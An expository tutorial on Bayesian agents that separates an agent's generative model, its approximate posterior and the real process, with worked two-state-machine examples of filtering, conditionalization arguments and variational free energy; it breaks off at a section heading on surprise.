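# Generative models and real dynamics in Bayesian agents

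## The agent's model, its beliefs and the real process

A Bayesian agent represents its uncertainty about the world as probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule as it receives observations. A robot that estimates its position from noisy range readings is one example, and some theories in neuroscience also treat animals as Bayesian agents. The agent interprets its observations using a *generative model*, a probabilistic account of how conditions in the world change and how they produce what the agent observes. The world's real dynamics may differ from this model, slightly or greatly. Much of the theory of Bayesian agents concerns how far the agent's beliefs can be trusted when they do.

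That theory uses three probability distributions that are easy to confuse. The *generative model*, P, assigns a joint probability to each combination of hidden states of the world and observations the agent might make. The *approximate posterior*, Q, is the belief about the hidden states that the agent actually computes. It is usually a simplification, because exact Bayesian calculation requires too much computation in all but small models. The *real process*, P*, is the dynamics that actually produce the observations. Unlike P and Q, it is not part of the agent, which has access only to the observations it produces.

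Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, draw the boundary between agent and world inside the robot's body. The robot's action is the signal it sends to its motors, and its observation is the signal it receives from its sensor, so a slipping wheel or a noisy camera belongs to the real process. They describe that process as generally inaccessible to the agent, but add that modellers often give the agent knowledge of parts of it to keep the computation simple. This practice helps explain why the distinction between the agent's model and the real process is easy to miss, since P and P* agree by construction in a simulation where the programmer has copied the true values into the agent.

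### A machine with two states

In a small example, a machine is always in one of two states, A or B, and nobody can look inside. Each state has probability 0.5 at the start. At each time step, the machine actually keeps its state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. A sensor gives one reading per time step, "A" or "B", which is correct with probability 0.8.

An agent watches the sensor. It knows the starting odds and how reliable the sensor is, but it wrongly assumes that the machine keeps its state with probability 0.7. P and P* differ only in this probability.

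A *hidden state* (s) is a condition of the world that the agent cannot observe directly, in this case whether the machine is in A or B. An *observation* (o) is the sensor reading at one step, such as "A". The *prior* is the distribution over hidden states before an observation arrives, which at the first step is 0.5 for each state. The *likelihood* is the probability of an observation given a hidden state. For the reading "A", it is 0.8 if the machine is in A and 0.2 if it is in B. The *transition probability* is the probability of the next state given the present one. The probability of staying in the same state is 0.7 in the agent's model and 0.9 in the real machine.

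These pieces, multiplied together, make up the generative model:

P(s₁, s₂, …, o₁, o₂, …) = P(s₁) P(o₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁) P(o₂|s₂) × P(s₃|s₂) P(o₃|s₃) × …

The word "generative" is fairly literal, since one can run P as a simulator by drawing a starting state, drawing a reading from it, letting the state stay or switch, drawing the next reading, and so on. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) likewise explains the name by the agent's ability to generate the most likely next state and the observation that would follow from it.

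Now suppose the agent has a button that sends the machine back to state A. The set-up is then a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. "Partially observable" refers to the hidden states, and "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) defines a POMDP by sets of states, observations and actions, a rule for transitions, a rule by which states emit observations, and a final time step. The paper uses this form for both the environment and the agent's model of it, but the probabilities in the two can differ. At the start, an agent may know none of the real transition and emission probabilities and have to learn them from what it observes.

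### Posterior, surprisal and KL divergence

The *posterior* is the distribution over hidden states once the observations are in. Bayes' rule gives it as

P(s|o) = P(o|s) P(s) / P(o),

that is, likelihood times prior, divided by the total probability that the model gave to the observation. The agent's probability for state A after three readings of "A" is a posterior. So is its probability, after five readings, that the machine had been in A at the second step. Engineers have separate names for these tasks, and Torresan and colleagues keep them apart: filtering uses past and present observations to estimate the present state, smoothing also brings in later observations, and prediction uses past observations alone.

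*Surprisal* is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to what was observed. Consider two successive readings. If the machine has kept its state, they agree when the sensor was right both times or wrong both times, which has probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If the machine has switched, they agree when the sensor erred exactly once, which has probability 0.32. The readings therefore agree with probability 0.7 × 0.68 + 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.572 under the agent's model, P, and 0.644 under the real process, P*. Half of each probability is for the sequence "A", "A", so that sequence has probability 0.286 under P and 0.322 under P*. Using natural logarithms, its surprisal is 1.25 nats under P and 1.13 nats under P*.

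The surprisal of an observation therefore depends on the model used to evaluate it. *Introducing a Bayesian model of selective attention based on active inference* makes this explicit by writing surprise as −ln P(õ|m), where õ is the sequence of observations and m is the model. Many texts leave out the m. Surprisal also has little to do with the feeling of surprise. Every sequence of five readings from the machine has fairly high surprisal because the probability is divided among 32 possible sequences.

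*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one distribution departs from another. It is the expected log ratio of the two, taken under the first:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(s) ln [Q(s)/P(s)].

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. When the machine is in state A, its next state is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, but the agent expects 0.7 and 0.3. The divergence of the real probabilities from the agent's is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.116 nats. Reversing the order gives about 0.154 nats, because the divergence is not symmetric.

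### Two meanings of "true posterior"

Writers on approximate inference often say that Q approximates the "true posterior". This can mean either the exact posterior under the agent's model or the posterior under the real process. If Q is close to the first, the agent has reasoned soundly from its model, but its beliefs may not be useful if the model describes the real process badly.

The term can mean the *exact posterior*, P(s|o), which Bayes' rule yields from the agent's own model and the observations, or the *reference posterior*, P*(s|o), which it would yield from the real process and the same observations. If the agent watching the machine made no arithmetic errors, it would get the exact posterior. An engineer who knew that the real transition probability is 0.9 would do the same arithmetic and get the reference posterior. The two agree after the first sensor reading, since the agent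 has the starting odds and the sensor right. They differ from the second reading on, because the calculation then includes the transition probability, which the agent has wrong.

The reference posterior matches frequencies in the real process, while the agent's exact posterior does not. If we ran thousands of copies of the machine and kept only those whose sensors read "A", "A", "B", the share in state A at the third step would settle at the probability given by the reference posterior. The agent's exact posterior gives a different probability because it is calculated using 0.7. Both posteriors are distributions over states, whereas each machine is in either A or B. Even someone who knows P* perfectly remains uncertain which state a machine is in, because the sensor makes errors.

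Most papers in this literature compute Q with variational inference, a family of methods for approximating the exact posterior P(s|o). These methods search a manageable set of distributions for the one closest to P(s|o) by minimising variational free energy, whose formula contains Q, P and the observations but not P*. Torresan and colleagues define Q as an approximation of the posterior that results from applying Bayes' rule to the generative model. *Scaling active inference* (Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues, 2019) uses an upright p for the true dynamics and an italic *p* for the agent's model, and it writes the posterior that Q approximates with the italic *p*.

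Verbal explanations are looser than the equations. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019), in *A tale of two densities*, write that free energy equals surprisal when the organism's expectations match "the actual posterior probability over external states". A reader could easily take "actual" to mean the reference posterior. By the equation that they give earlier in the article, the statement holds for the exact posterior under the generative model, and in general only for that. They also write that the organism's Q comes to approximate the statistics of the generative process. That is a much stronger claim, and it needs a further premise, namely that the generative model resembles the process. (They have their own view of where the model resides: an organism's behaviour entails it, they argue, and brain states do not encode it.)

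Better computation can narrow the gap between Q and the exact posterior, but only a better model can narrow the gap between the exact posterior and the reference posterior.

### When the two posteriors can be compared

The second gap has a definite size only if P and P* describe the same hidden states. In the machine example they do, so one can compare the agent's probability for A with the engineer's. In general, P and P* may describe different states. *The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2013) includes two sets of states in its definition of active inference, the true states of the world and the "fictive or hidden" states of the agent's model. *Decision, Inference, and Information* (Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré, 2025) likewise uses w for the states of the world and s for the states in the agent's model, with one set of observations linking them.

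Biehl and colleagues explain that the agent enters its recorded sensor values and actions into its model, so the model must have the same possible sensor values and actions as the real loop. The modelled environment states can be anything that works. The modeller can even use the agent's whole history of observations and actions as the "state", which makes the result equivalent, in a finite setting, to a well-known idealised agent from universal reinforcement learning. No state in such a model corresponds to the machine being in A. *Phi fluctuates with surprisal* gives a more ordinary reason for a mismatch. The fitting procedure in active inference favours simplicity as well as accuracy, so the model tends to leave out irrelevant parts of the environment.

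Suppose a second agent models the machine with three levels of wear. Its posterior is a distribution over three levels and the reference posterior is a distribution over A and B, so the KL divergence between them is undefined. Mapping wear levels to A and B would require an extra assumption that P does not contain. However, one can still compare the probabilities that the agent's model and the real process give to sequences of readings. For example, one can compute how often the three-level model predicts that successive readings will agree and compare the result with 0.644.

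Even if the agent's model has as many states as the machine, we still need to work out which states correspond. Suppose the agent uses two states, X and Y, and expects the sensor to read "A" 20 per cent of the time in X and 80 per cent in Y. If the rest of its model matches the machine, it predicts the readings with the correct probabilities, and its X corresponds to the machine's B and its Y to A. Matching X with A and Y with B would make its beliefs look badly wrong.

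### Where the vocabulary comes from

The pairing of a "generative" with a "recognition" model goes back to neural network research of the 1990s. In *The Helmholtz Machine*, Dayan, Hinton and colleagues (1995) wanted a network to discover the structure in a set of patterns by building a generative model whose random samples would be likely to produce them. Since each pattern could arise in exponentially many ways, they maximised an easily computed lower bound on the probability of the data. The generative part of the network worked down from hidden causes to patterns, and the recognition part worked up from a pattern to its probable causes. Q developed from the recognition part, and some papers still call it the "recognition density". The machine is named after Hermann von Helmholtz, who described perception as a form of inference in the nineteenth century.

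Those patterns were independent draws, with no state carrying over from one to the next. Bayesian filtering, the branch of estimation theory that tracks a changing hidden state such as an aircraft's position from noisy signals, added change over time. Active inference, a framework from theoretical neuroscience that Karl Friston developed, combined the two approaches and added action. Because the agent now influences what it observes, the environment needed its own name, and this literature calls it the *generative process*. The term has caused much confusion because it is so similar to "generative model". *A Variational Approach to Scripts* describes the model and the process as linked only by the data that the world generates and the actions that the agent selects.

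Notation varies even more than terminology. Biehl and colleagues use q for the agent's model, which most of the active inference literature calls P or p. Other papers use Q for the real process and P for the model, so the divergence of Q from P concerns the world in one paper and the agent's computation in another. The star can also mislead, because Sweeney and colleagues and Torresan and colleagues use it to mark the agent's preferred outcomes, not the real process.

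| Work | Real process | Agent's model | Belief the agent computes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friston and colleagues | R | P | Q |
| Biehl and colleagues | p | q | r |
| Tschantz and colleagues | upright p | italic *p* | q |
| Sweeney and colleagues | no letter of its own; its states are w | p | q |
| Torresan and colleagues | transition and emission functions | P | Q |
| *Active inference for action-unaware agents* | P | P | Q |

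## How an observation changes the agent's beliefs

At every time step, an agent that tracks a changing hidden state predicts the present state from its previous belief, then corrects the prediction using the new observation. Engineers call this procedure the *Bayes filter*. Both calculations use the generative model P, not the real process P*.

The prediction step uses only P's transition probabilities. For each state that the machine might be in now, the agent adds up the ways in which it could have got there:

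P(sₜ | o₁,…,oₜ₋₁) = Σ P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) P(sₜ₋₁ | o₁,…,oₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the possible previous states. (An agent that can act, for example by pressing the reset button, uses the transition probabilities for the action it took.) The correction step multiplies each predicted probability by P's likelihood of the observation that actually arrived, and then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

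P(sₜ | o₁,…,oₜ) = P(oₜ | sₜ) P(sₜ | o₁,…,oₜ₋₁) / P(oₜ | o₁,…,oₜ₋₁).

The denominator is the model's probability of the new observation given the earlier ones. The result is the exact posterior over the current state, and the next prediction starts from it.

### Three readings from the machine

Suppose the sensor on the two-state machine reads "A", "A", "B". The table shows how the probability of state A changes for the agent, which assumes a staying probability of 0.7, and for the engineer, who knows it is 0.9.

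| Step | Agent (P) | Engineer (P*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any reading | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct for "A" | 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.80 | 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.80 |
| Predict | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 |
| Correct for "A" | 0.496 / (0.496 + 0.076) = 0.867 | 0.592 / (0.592 + 0.052) = 0.919 |
| Predict | 0.7 × 0.867 + 0.3 × 0.133 = 0.647 | 0.9 × 0.919 + 0.1 × 0.081 = 0.835 |
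| Correct for "B" | 0.129 / (0.129 + 0.283) = 0.31 | 0.167 / (0.167 + 0.132) = 0.56 |

In each correction, the two terms in the denominator are the predicted probability of A times the likelihood of the reading given A, and the same product for B. For the last reading, the likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2 are switched between A and B.

The agent concludes that the machine is probably in B, while the engineer concludes that it is probably in A. Both calculate correctly, and the reading "B" divides the odds on A by four for each of them, so they disagree only because of the prediction step. The engineer knows that the machine rarely switches, and so considers a sensor error a more likely explanation for a single "B" than the agent does. The engineer's probability is the reference posterior, so if the agent had to name the more likely state, it would name B and be wrong more often than right.

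Only the three readings in the agent's calculation, "A", "A" and "B", came from the world. The agent already had all the other numbers, including the sensor's reliability of 0.8. If someone disconnected the machine and played the agent a recording of the same readings, its posterior would again be 0.31. If the sensor jammed on "A", the agent's probability for A would level off at about 0.88, whatever the machine did.

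### Learning an unknown parameter

So far the agent has assumed that the staying probability is 0.7. A more cautious agent might instead give a probability of 0.5 to each of two values, 0.7 and 0.9. It can learn which is right with the same filter by adding the unknown staying probability, θ, to the hidden state, which then has four combinations of machine state and θ. Since θ does not change over time, the prediction step moves probability between A and B but never between 0.7 and 0.9. The correction step moves probability towards whichever value of θ made the reading more probable.

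The first "A" has probability 0.5 under both values, so the agent learns nothing about θ from it. The second "A" has probability 0.644 if θ is 0.9 and 0.572 if θ is 0.7, which raises the agent's probability for 0.9 to 0.644 / (0.644 + 0.572), or 0.53. The "B" has probability 0.299 if θ is 0.9 and 0.412 if θ is 0.7, which lowers the agent's probability for 0.9 to 0.45. The agent has updated correctly, but it now gives the true value, 0.9, slightly less probability than it did at the start, because the sequence "A", "A", "B" is more probable under 0.7 (0.118) than under 0.9 (0.096). The agent's probability for state A is now the weighted average 0.45 × 0.56 + 0.55 × 0.31, or about 0.42.

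Over a long run of readings, the agent would come to favour 0.9, but only because it gave that value some probability at the start. An agent that considers only 0.6 and 0.7 can never arrive at 0.9, because the correction step multiplies probabilities, so a probability of zero stays at zero. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, made the general point in episode 14 of the AXRP podcast (2022) that, apart from some special cases, Bayesian agents have guarantees only in environments that match something in their prior.

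### Where the agent gets its model

On the discussion site LessWrong, royf (2012) derived the filter for an agent in a changing world in *The Bayesian Agent*, using p for the way states change and σ for the way they produce observations. A reader, Richard Kennaway, objected that the formula needs both p and σ, but neither is part of the agent, which has only its sequence of observations. His objection raises the question of how the agent can run the filter without knowing the real dynamics.

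royf accepted that this was essentially true and answered that the designer uses p and σ when building the agent's update procedure. The agent itself need not be "aware" of them. The example was a Mars rover. Its designers know the gravity on Mars and can build the software and even the hardware around it. They do not know the wind speed at the landing site, so the rover has to measure it, and the wind speed goes into the hidden state. Even then the designers know something about how quickly the wind is likely to change, and that knowledge goes into p. In principle they could treat all of physics as unknown in this way, but the more the agent leaves open, the harder it is to learn.

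This is a good answer to the question of how the filter can run at all, but it changes the meaning of p. In the derivation, p stands for the dynamics of the world, while in the rover it stands for the designers' estimate of them. The difference matters for the post's main conclusion, that an agent should keep its Bayesian belief about the present state as its memory and can forget the observations. When p is right, the belief is a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that loses nothing relevant to the present state. But suppose an agent wrongly believes that the machine picks its state at random at every step, with a staying probability of 0.5. Its posterior then depends only on the last reading, so it gives state A a probability of 0.2 both after "A", "A", "B" and after "B", "B", "B". The reference posteriors are 0.56 and 0.05. The agent has lost information about the present state because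 earlier readings are irrelevant under its model.

An anonymous commenter on the same post made a related point using bowls of jellybeans. You draw three beans from a bowl and all are red. If the bowl started with ten red beans and ten white ones, the probability that the next is red falls from 0.5 to 7/17. If a monkey filled the bowl by adding red or white beans with equal probability, it stays at 0.5. If somebody filled it in unknown proportions, it rises to 4/5. The commenter concluded that with a bad prior one can learn "in the wrong direction".

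royf disagreed, and imagined 100 recording studios, each in use on half of all days, with a red light that means a session is on. At one rogue studio the light works in reverse. Three people see a red light at the rogue studio. Somebody who knows nothing about the lights stays at 50 per cent, somebody who knows that one studio is rogue but not which one goes to 99 per cent, and somebody who knows that this is the rogue studio is sure that it is empty. Nobody has updated incorrectly, royf argued, and only reality makes them right or wrong. Another reader replied that someone is still moving in the wrong direction, even if we cannot tell who. Both are right, I think it fair to say of the pair: the 99 per cent is the correct exact posterior for that person's model, and it is also a move away from the fact that the studio is empty.

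### Other routes from the world to the agent's beliefs

Within a run of the filter, the world affects the agent's beliefs only through the values of the observations. Before the run, the world may also have shaped the agent's prior, through evolution in an animal or through design or training in a machine. The rover's software suits Martian gravity before the rover has made any measurements, because its designers had evidence about Mars. A model can therefore resemble the real process for reasons unrelated to the agent's own observations. But it resembles the conditions that shaped it, so the same rover would have the wrong value for gravity on the Moon.

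The filter also assumes that the agent is certain what it observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides the effect of evidence into two stages. In the earlier one, which involves no inference, the probability of the evidence statement rises to 1. The agent then conditions on that statement. Bayes' rule governs only the conditioning. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey pointed out in 1965 that experience often leaves us less than certain, and he proposed a more general rule for such cases. Trpin describes this rule, *Jeffrey conditioning*, as a common prescription for uncertain evidence. If the agent ends up with probability q that the first reading was "A", the rule gives

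P_new(s) = q P(s | "A") + (1 − q) P(s | "B").

Suppose the agent glimpses the display in bad light and is 90 per cent sure that it showed "A". Its probability for state A becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, compared with 0.80 if it had seen "A" clearly. When q = 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary update.

Jeffrey's rule takes q as given, and nothing in P determines whether 90 per cent was a reasonable response to the glimpse. One way to use the ordinary update here is to treat the glimpse itself as the observation. If a glimpse like this one is nine times as probable when the display shows "A" as when it shows "B", this also gives 0.74. The model then needs likelihoods for glimpses, which the agent may never have considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) reports a proposal by Jason Konek for such cases. After the experience,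 the agent can add the proposition "I learned that" to its model, where "that" refers to the experience, work out how probable the experience was under each hypothesis, and then condition on it.

Both rules also leave certain conditional probabilities unchanged. According to Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, ordinary conditioning is right when the agent now fully believes the proposition and the proposition's relevance to everything else has not changed. Perception can seem to violate the second condition. Someone who sees a red hat becomes more confident that the hat is red, but ought to lose that confidence on learning that the lighting is red. If the hat's colour and the lighting were independent in their prior, they remain independent after Jeffrey conditioning on the hat's colour, so learning about the lighting does not change the person's confidence that the hat is red.

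Gallow's *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence* argues from such problems that neither rule tells us how to respond when the force of the evidence depends on background theory, and offers a "holistic" rule instead. *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* defends Jeffrey's rule and argues that the holistic rule is a special case of it. Yablo's *Fine-Grained Evidence* (2026) proposes another generalization, for cases where we learn that something is true and at the same time change our minds about what makes it true. For an agent with a generative model, the hat example is less of a problem, provided the observation is "it looks red" and the modeller has thought to include the lighting as a hidden state. A red look is then probable if either the hat or the light is red, and learning that the light is red lowers the probability that the hat is.

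Observations can also lead an agent to give up its model, but this change in belief happens outside the filter and does not come from applying Bayes' rule to P. If the display showed "C", both likelihoods would be zero and the correction step would divide zero by zero. Leitgeb and Pettigrew leave the treatment of evidence with probability zero as an open problem. In a less extreme case, the agent might find that successive readings agree 64 per cent of the time, where its model predicts 57 per cent, and conclude that something is wrong. It could not reach that conclusion by filtering, because P fixes the staying probability at 0.7. The agent would have to check the model by some other method and think of a new hypothesis.

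### The accuracy argument for conditionalization

*Conditionalization* is philosophers' name for the rule that new beliefs should equal old beliefs conditional on the evidence. Greaves and Wallace (2006) gave one of the main arguments for it in *Justifying conditionalisation*. They asked which way of updating an agent should expect to lead to the most accurate beliefs. Suppose that, before the evidence arrives, an agent chooses a plan that assigns a set of beliefs to each thing the agent might learn. A scoring rule measures how close those beliefs come to the truth. One such rule penalises a probability x for state A by (1 − x)² if the machine is in A and by x² if it is in B. This rule is *strictly proper*, which means that an agent always expects its own probabilities to score better than any others. For strictly proper rules, the plan to conditionalize has higher expected accuracy than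 any other plan.

The proof is short in the version given by Pettigrew (2012), in *Bayesian epistemology III*. The possible observations divide the possible worlds into groups, one group for each observation. Within a group, the agent's prior conditional on that observation is itself a set of probabilities, and by strict propriety no other beliefs have as high an expected score by those probabilities. Multiplying each group's expected score by the group's prior probability and adding up gives

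Σ c(w) A(conditionalize, w) > Σ c(w) A(any other plan, w),

where w ranges over possible worlds, A is the accuracy score and c(w) is the agent's prior probability for w.

Because of the weights c(w), the theorem gives no assurance about the world. After "A", "A", "B", the agent's probability for state A is 0.31, and it expects a penalty of 0.215 for that belief. It expects a larger penalty, 0.276, for the engineer's probability of 0.56. The engineer expects a penalty of 0.246 for 0.56 and 0.307 for the agent's 0.31. Each expects to do better than the other, as the theorem requires, but long-run averages over real machines would match the engineer's figures. Topey's *Best Laid Plans* describes arguments of this type as showing what is best by the agent's "own lights".

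The theorem counts the engineer's plan as available to the agent. Topey explains that Greaves and Wallace do need to exclude some plans, since otherwise the best plan would be the "truth rule", which gives probability 1 to whatever is true. They count a plan as available only if it prescribes the same beliefs whenever the evidence is the same. The engineer's plan meets this condition, because anyone can apply Bayes' rule with 0.9 in place of 0.7. The agent would be more accurate on average if it followed this plan. It rejects the plan only because it expects, based on its prior, that the plan will do worse.

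Ray Briggs and Richard Pettigrew's *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2018) gives a version of the argument that does not rely on the agent's expectations. It scores the prior and the plan together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the plan is not to conditionalize on that prior, some other pair of prior and plan scores better in every possible world. If the plan is to conditionalize, no other pair does. This still does not guarantee real accuracy. The agent with 0.7 and the engineer with 0.9 both conditionalize on their priors, so the argument does not favour one over the other.

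Even for an agent with a good prior, the case for conditionalization is incomplete. The theorem is about planning, and Topey notes that the argument needs a further premise to conclude that the agent should stick to its plan once it has the evidence. By then the agent knows that the beliefs it used to make the plan are out of date.

Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, shows that the theorem also requires that whatever the agent learns is true and that the things it might learn are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. Where this fails, the plan the agent expects to be most accurate is to condition on having learned P, not just on P. Suppose the machine's sensor sometimes sends no reading, and does so more often in state B. An agent that treats this as learning nothing keeps its belief unchanged, whereas one that conditions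 on having received no reading shifts towards B. The filter makes the same shift if its possible observations include "no reading".

Horowitz

*Plans, Learning, and Deferring* (Horowitz 2025) describes a different problem, which arises when beliefs influence the facts. For example, a pet owner must choose between a red salamander and a spotted one, and will pick whichever you believe the pet to be. If you know only that the pet is a salamander, it seems rational to give each colour 50 per cent. Yet a plan to be certain that it is red would make you perfectly accurate, because the owner would then choose the red one. Horowitz concludes that conditionalization is a bad plan if we judge plans by the results of carrying them out, although it is still good to be disposed to conditionalize. The two-state machine avoids this problem because its state does not depend on what the agent believes.

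## Approximate beliefs and what minimising free energy guarantees

For one machine with two states, the Bayes filter takes a few multiplications per reading. In a factory with 30 such machines, each of which can affect the others, the hidden state is a combination of 30 conditions, and there are 2³⁰ combinations, or just over a billion. To correct its beliefs exactly, the agent has to divide by the total probability that P assigned to the observation, called the *evidence*. Computing the evidence generally means adding up a term for every combination.

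The evidence is often much harder to compute in realistic models. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) gives the example of sorting n data points into K clusters whose centres are also unknown, where the evidence is a sum over Kⁿ possible assignments. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) points out that a model with only 80 parameters, each with ten possible values, needs a sum of 10⁸⁰ terms.

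One way round this is *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which draws a long series of random samples whose frequencies approach the exact posterior. It is accurate if it runs long enough, but it can be slow. *Variational inference* avoids the sum by searching a family of manageable distributions for the Q with the smallest KL divergence to the exact posterior. The simplest family, *mean-field*, treats the hidden variables as independent of each other, so a Q for the factory needs 30 probabilities instead of a billion. Blei and colleagues suggest sampling for a small, expensive data set and a trusted model, and variational inference for a data set such as a billion text documents.

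The speed comes with a loss of accuracy. Suppose two machines are each equally likely to be in A or B, and a perfect detector then reports that their states match. The exact posterior gives probability 0.5 to "both in A" and 0.5 to "both in B". A mean-field Q cannot represent this dependence between the machines. If it gives each machine an even chance of being in A or B, half of its probability falls on mismatches, which the exact posterior rules out, so the KL divergence is infinite. The best available Q assigns probability 1 either to both machines being in A or to both being in B. Variational inference usually underestimates the spread of the posterior, and this is an extreme case. Blei and colleagues attribute the underestimation to the quantity that variational inference minimises.

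### Variational free energy

It may seem impossible to search for the distribution closest to P(s|o) without knowing P(s|o). Variational inference gets round this by minimising a different quantity, the *variational free energy*:

F(Q) = Σ Q(s) ln [Q(s) / P(s, o)].

The denominator is the joint probability of the state and the observation. By the rules of probability, P(s, o) = P(s|o) P(o). Substituting this and splitting the logarithm gives

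F(Q) = Σ Q(s) ln [Q(s) / P(s|o)] − ln P(o).

The sum is the KL divergence from Q to the exact posterior, and −ln P(o) is the surprisal of the observation under P. For a given observation, the surprisal does not depend on Q, so lowering the free energy by changing Q lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the free energy is never less than the surprisal.

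The agent can calculate F from the original formula without knowing the evidence or the exact posterior, because P(s, o) for any one state is the likelihood times the prior. If there are too many states to list, it can estimate the average in the formula by drawing states at random from Q. Machine learning researchers usually maximise minus F, which they call the *evidence lower bound* or ELBO.

### The second reading from the machine

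In the single-machine example, the agent that assumes a staying probability of 0.7 had predicted state A with probability 0.62 before the second "A" arrived. After it arrived, the joint probabilities were 0.496 for state A and 0.076 for state B, so the evidence was 0.572 and the exact posterior for A was 0.867.

Nobody needs an approximation here, but suppose that at this step the agent can choose only among the probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. For Q(A) = 0.75, the free energy is

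0.75 ln (0.75 / 0.496) + 0.25 ln (0.25 / 0.076) = 0.608 nats,

which is lower than for the other four. The table compares this belief with some that the agent could hold if it were free to choose any probability.

| Q(A) | Free energy | Surprisal under P | KL divergence to the exact posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.62, the prediction left unchanged | 0.750 | 0.559 | 0.191 |
| 0.75 | 0.608 | 0.559 | 0.049 |
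| 0.867, the exact posterior | 0.559 | 0.559 | 0 |
| 0.919, the reference posterior | 0.572 | 0.559 | 0.013 |

The last row is the engineer's belief. It is the better belief about the machine, but its free energy is higher than the minimum. If the agent started with this belief and minimised free energy, it would move from 0.919 down to 0.867.

The same free energy also splits into a term for how far Q has moved from the prediction and a term for how badly Q accounts for the reading. De Vries calls the first complexity and the second, with its sign reversed, accuracy. For Q(A) = 0.75, the two terms are 0.038 and 0.570 nats. Both are calculated with P's own prediction and likelihoods, so this split adds no information about the real machine.

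### Two gaps

Of the two gaps that separate Q(A) = 0.75 from the reference posterior, inference works only on the one between Q and the exact posterior. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) is explicit about this: minimising free energy brings Q close to the posterior obtained from the generative model, but leaves open how that model relates to the process that generates the observations. (The paper goes on to propose a formal account of that relation.)

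Inference may not fully close even the gap it works on. The family may not contain the exact posterior, and the search can stop at a Q that is not the best in the family. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes the second problem in a type of neural network that learns P and Q together. Early in training, the network can settle into a state that is hard to leave, where Q roughly repeats the prior whatever the observation is. For the machine, that would mean staying in the first row of the table.

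The two errors can also offset each other. An agent that carelessly settled on Q(A) = 0.9 would approximate its exact posterior poorly but have a better belief about the machine than that posterior. Such luck is unreliable, but it means that a more accurate inference algorithm can make the beliefs of an agent with a false model worse.

*Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* (Wang and Blei, 2019) compares the two errors for an agent that learns fixed parameters and uses them to predict new data. The approximation error is the distance between the predictions of the approximate and exact posteriors, and the error from the false model is the distance between the exact posterior's predictions and the true distribution. Under the paper's conditions, the approximation error vanishes as data accumulate, but the error from the false model remains. The approximation error vanishes because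 the exact posterior concentrates on a single set of parameter values, which a mean-field Q can represent even though it treats the variables as independent.

Wang and Blei's basic theorem assumes independent observations and a fixed number of unknowns. It could apply to an unknown such as a sensor's reliability, but it does not imply that an approximation of the machine's current state will improve, because that state is a new unknown at every step. They also warn that when the model is false, neither the exact nor the approximate posterior is a reliable guide to how uncertain one should be.

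### Fitting the model as well

So far P has been fixed. If the agent can also adjust P's parameters, minimising free energy can improve the model, because the surprisal is no longer a constant. To see what it can achieve, take the average over the observations that the real process produces:

−Σ P*(o) ln P(o) = −Σ P*(o) ln P*(o) + Σ P*(o) ln [P*(o) / P(o)].

The left-hand side is the average surprisal under the agent's model. The first term on the right is the *entropy* of the data, which measures how unpredictable the observations are even for someone who knows P*. The second term is the KL divergence from P* to P, calculated over observations. Changing the model does not affect the entropy, so the agent can lower average surprisal on a given stream of data only by bringing P's predictions closer to the real frequencies.

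For the machine, the second reading agrees with the first with probability 0.644 under P* and 0.572 under P. The average surprisal of the second reading, given the first, is 0.662 nats. Of this, 0.651 is entropy and only 0.011 comes from the agent's mistake about the staying probability.

Adding the average gap between Q and the exact posterior gives the average free energy, as *Variational Encoders and Autoencoders* (2021) sets out:

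average F = entropy of the data + KL divergence from P* to P + average KL divergence from Q to the exact posterior.

Kingma and Welling derive the same result for a finite data set, with the observed frequencies in place of P*. They call the method "two for one" because the same optimisation improves both the generative model and the approximation. This holds only approximately, because the optimisation lowers the sum and can do so while making one of its terms larger.

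The agent that can choose only multiples of 0.25 illustrates this. Suppose it does the first step exactly, picks the best permitted Q at the second, and compares its model with one that has the true staying probability.

| Staying probability in P | Entropy of the second reading | KL divergence from P* to P | Average KL divergence from Q to the exact posterior | Average free energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
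| 0.7 (false) | 0.651 | 0.011 | 0.033 | 0.695 |
| 0.9 (true) | 0.651 | 0 | 0.059 | 0.710 |

The false model has the lower free energy because its exact posteriors happen to lie closer to multiples of 0.25, which more than makes up for its worse predictions. An agent that chose between the two models by free energy would therefore choose the false one, however much data it had. If it could use any probability for Q, the last gap would be zero for both models and the true one would have the lower free energy. Blei and colleagues similarly caution that choosing between models by the evidence lower bound sometimes works in practice, but theory does not justify it.

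de Vries sees this as an advantage. On his reading, the surprisal is the cost of representing the problem and the KL divergence is the cost of solving it, so a robot with limited time and power may do better with a less faithful model that is easier to use. That is reasonable advice for an engineer. But the KL term measures how inaccurate the resulting belief is, and does not count the seconds or the energy spent in reaching it. And someone who wants to know what the world is like cannot assume that the model with the lowest free energy is the one closest to P*.

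### Two senses of "surprise"

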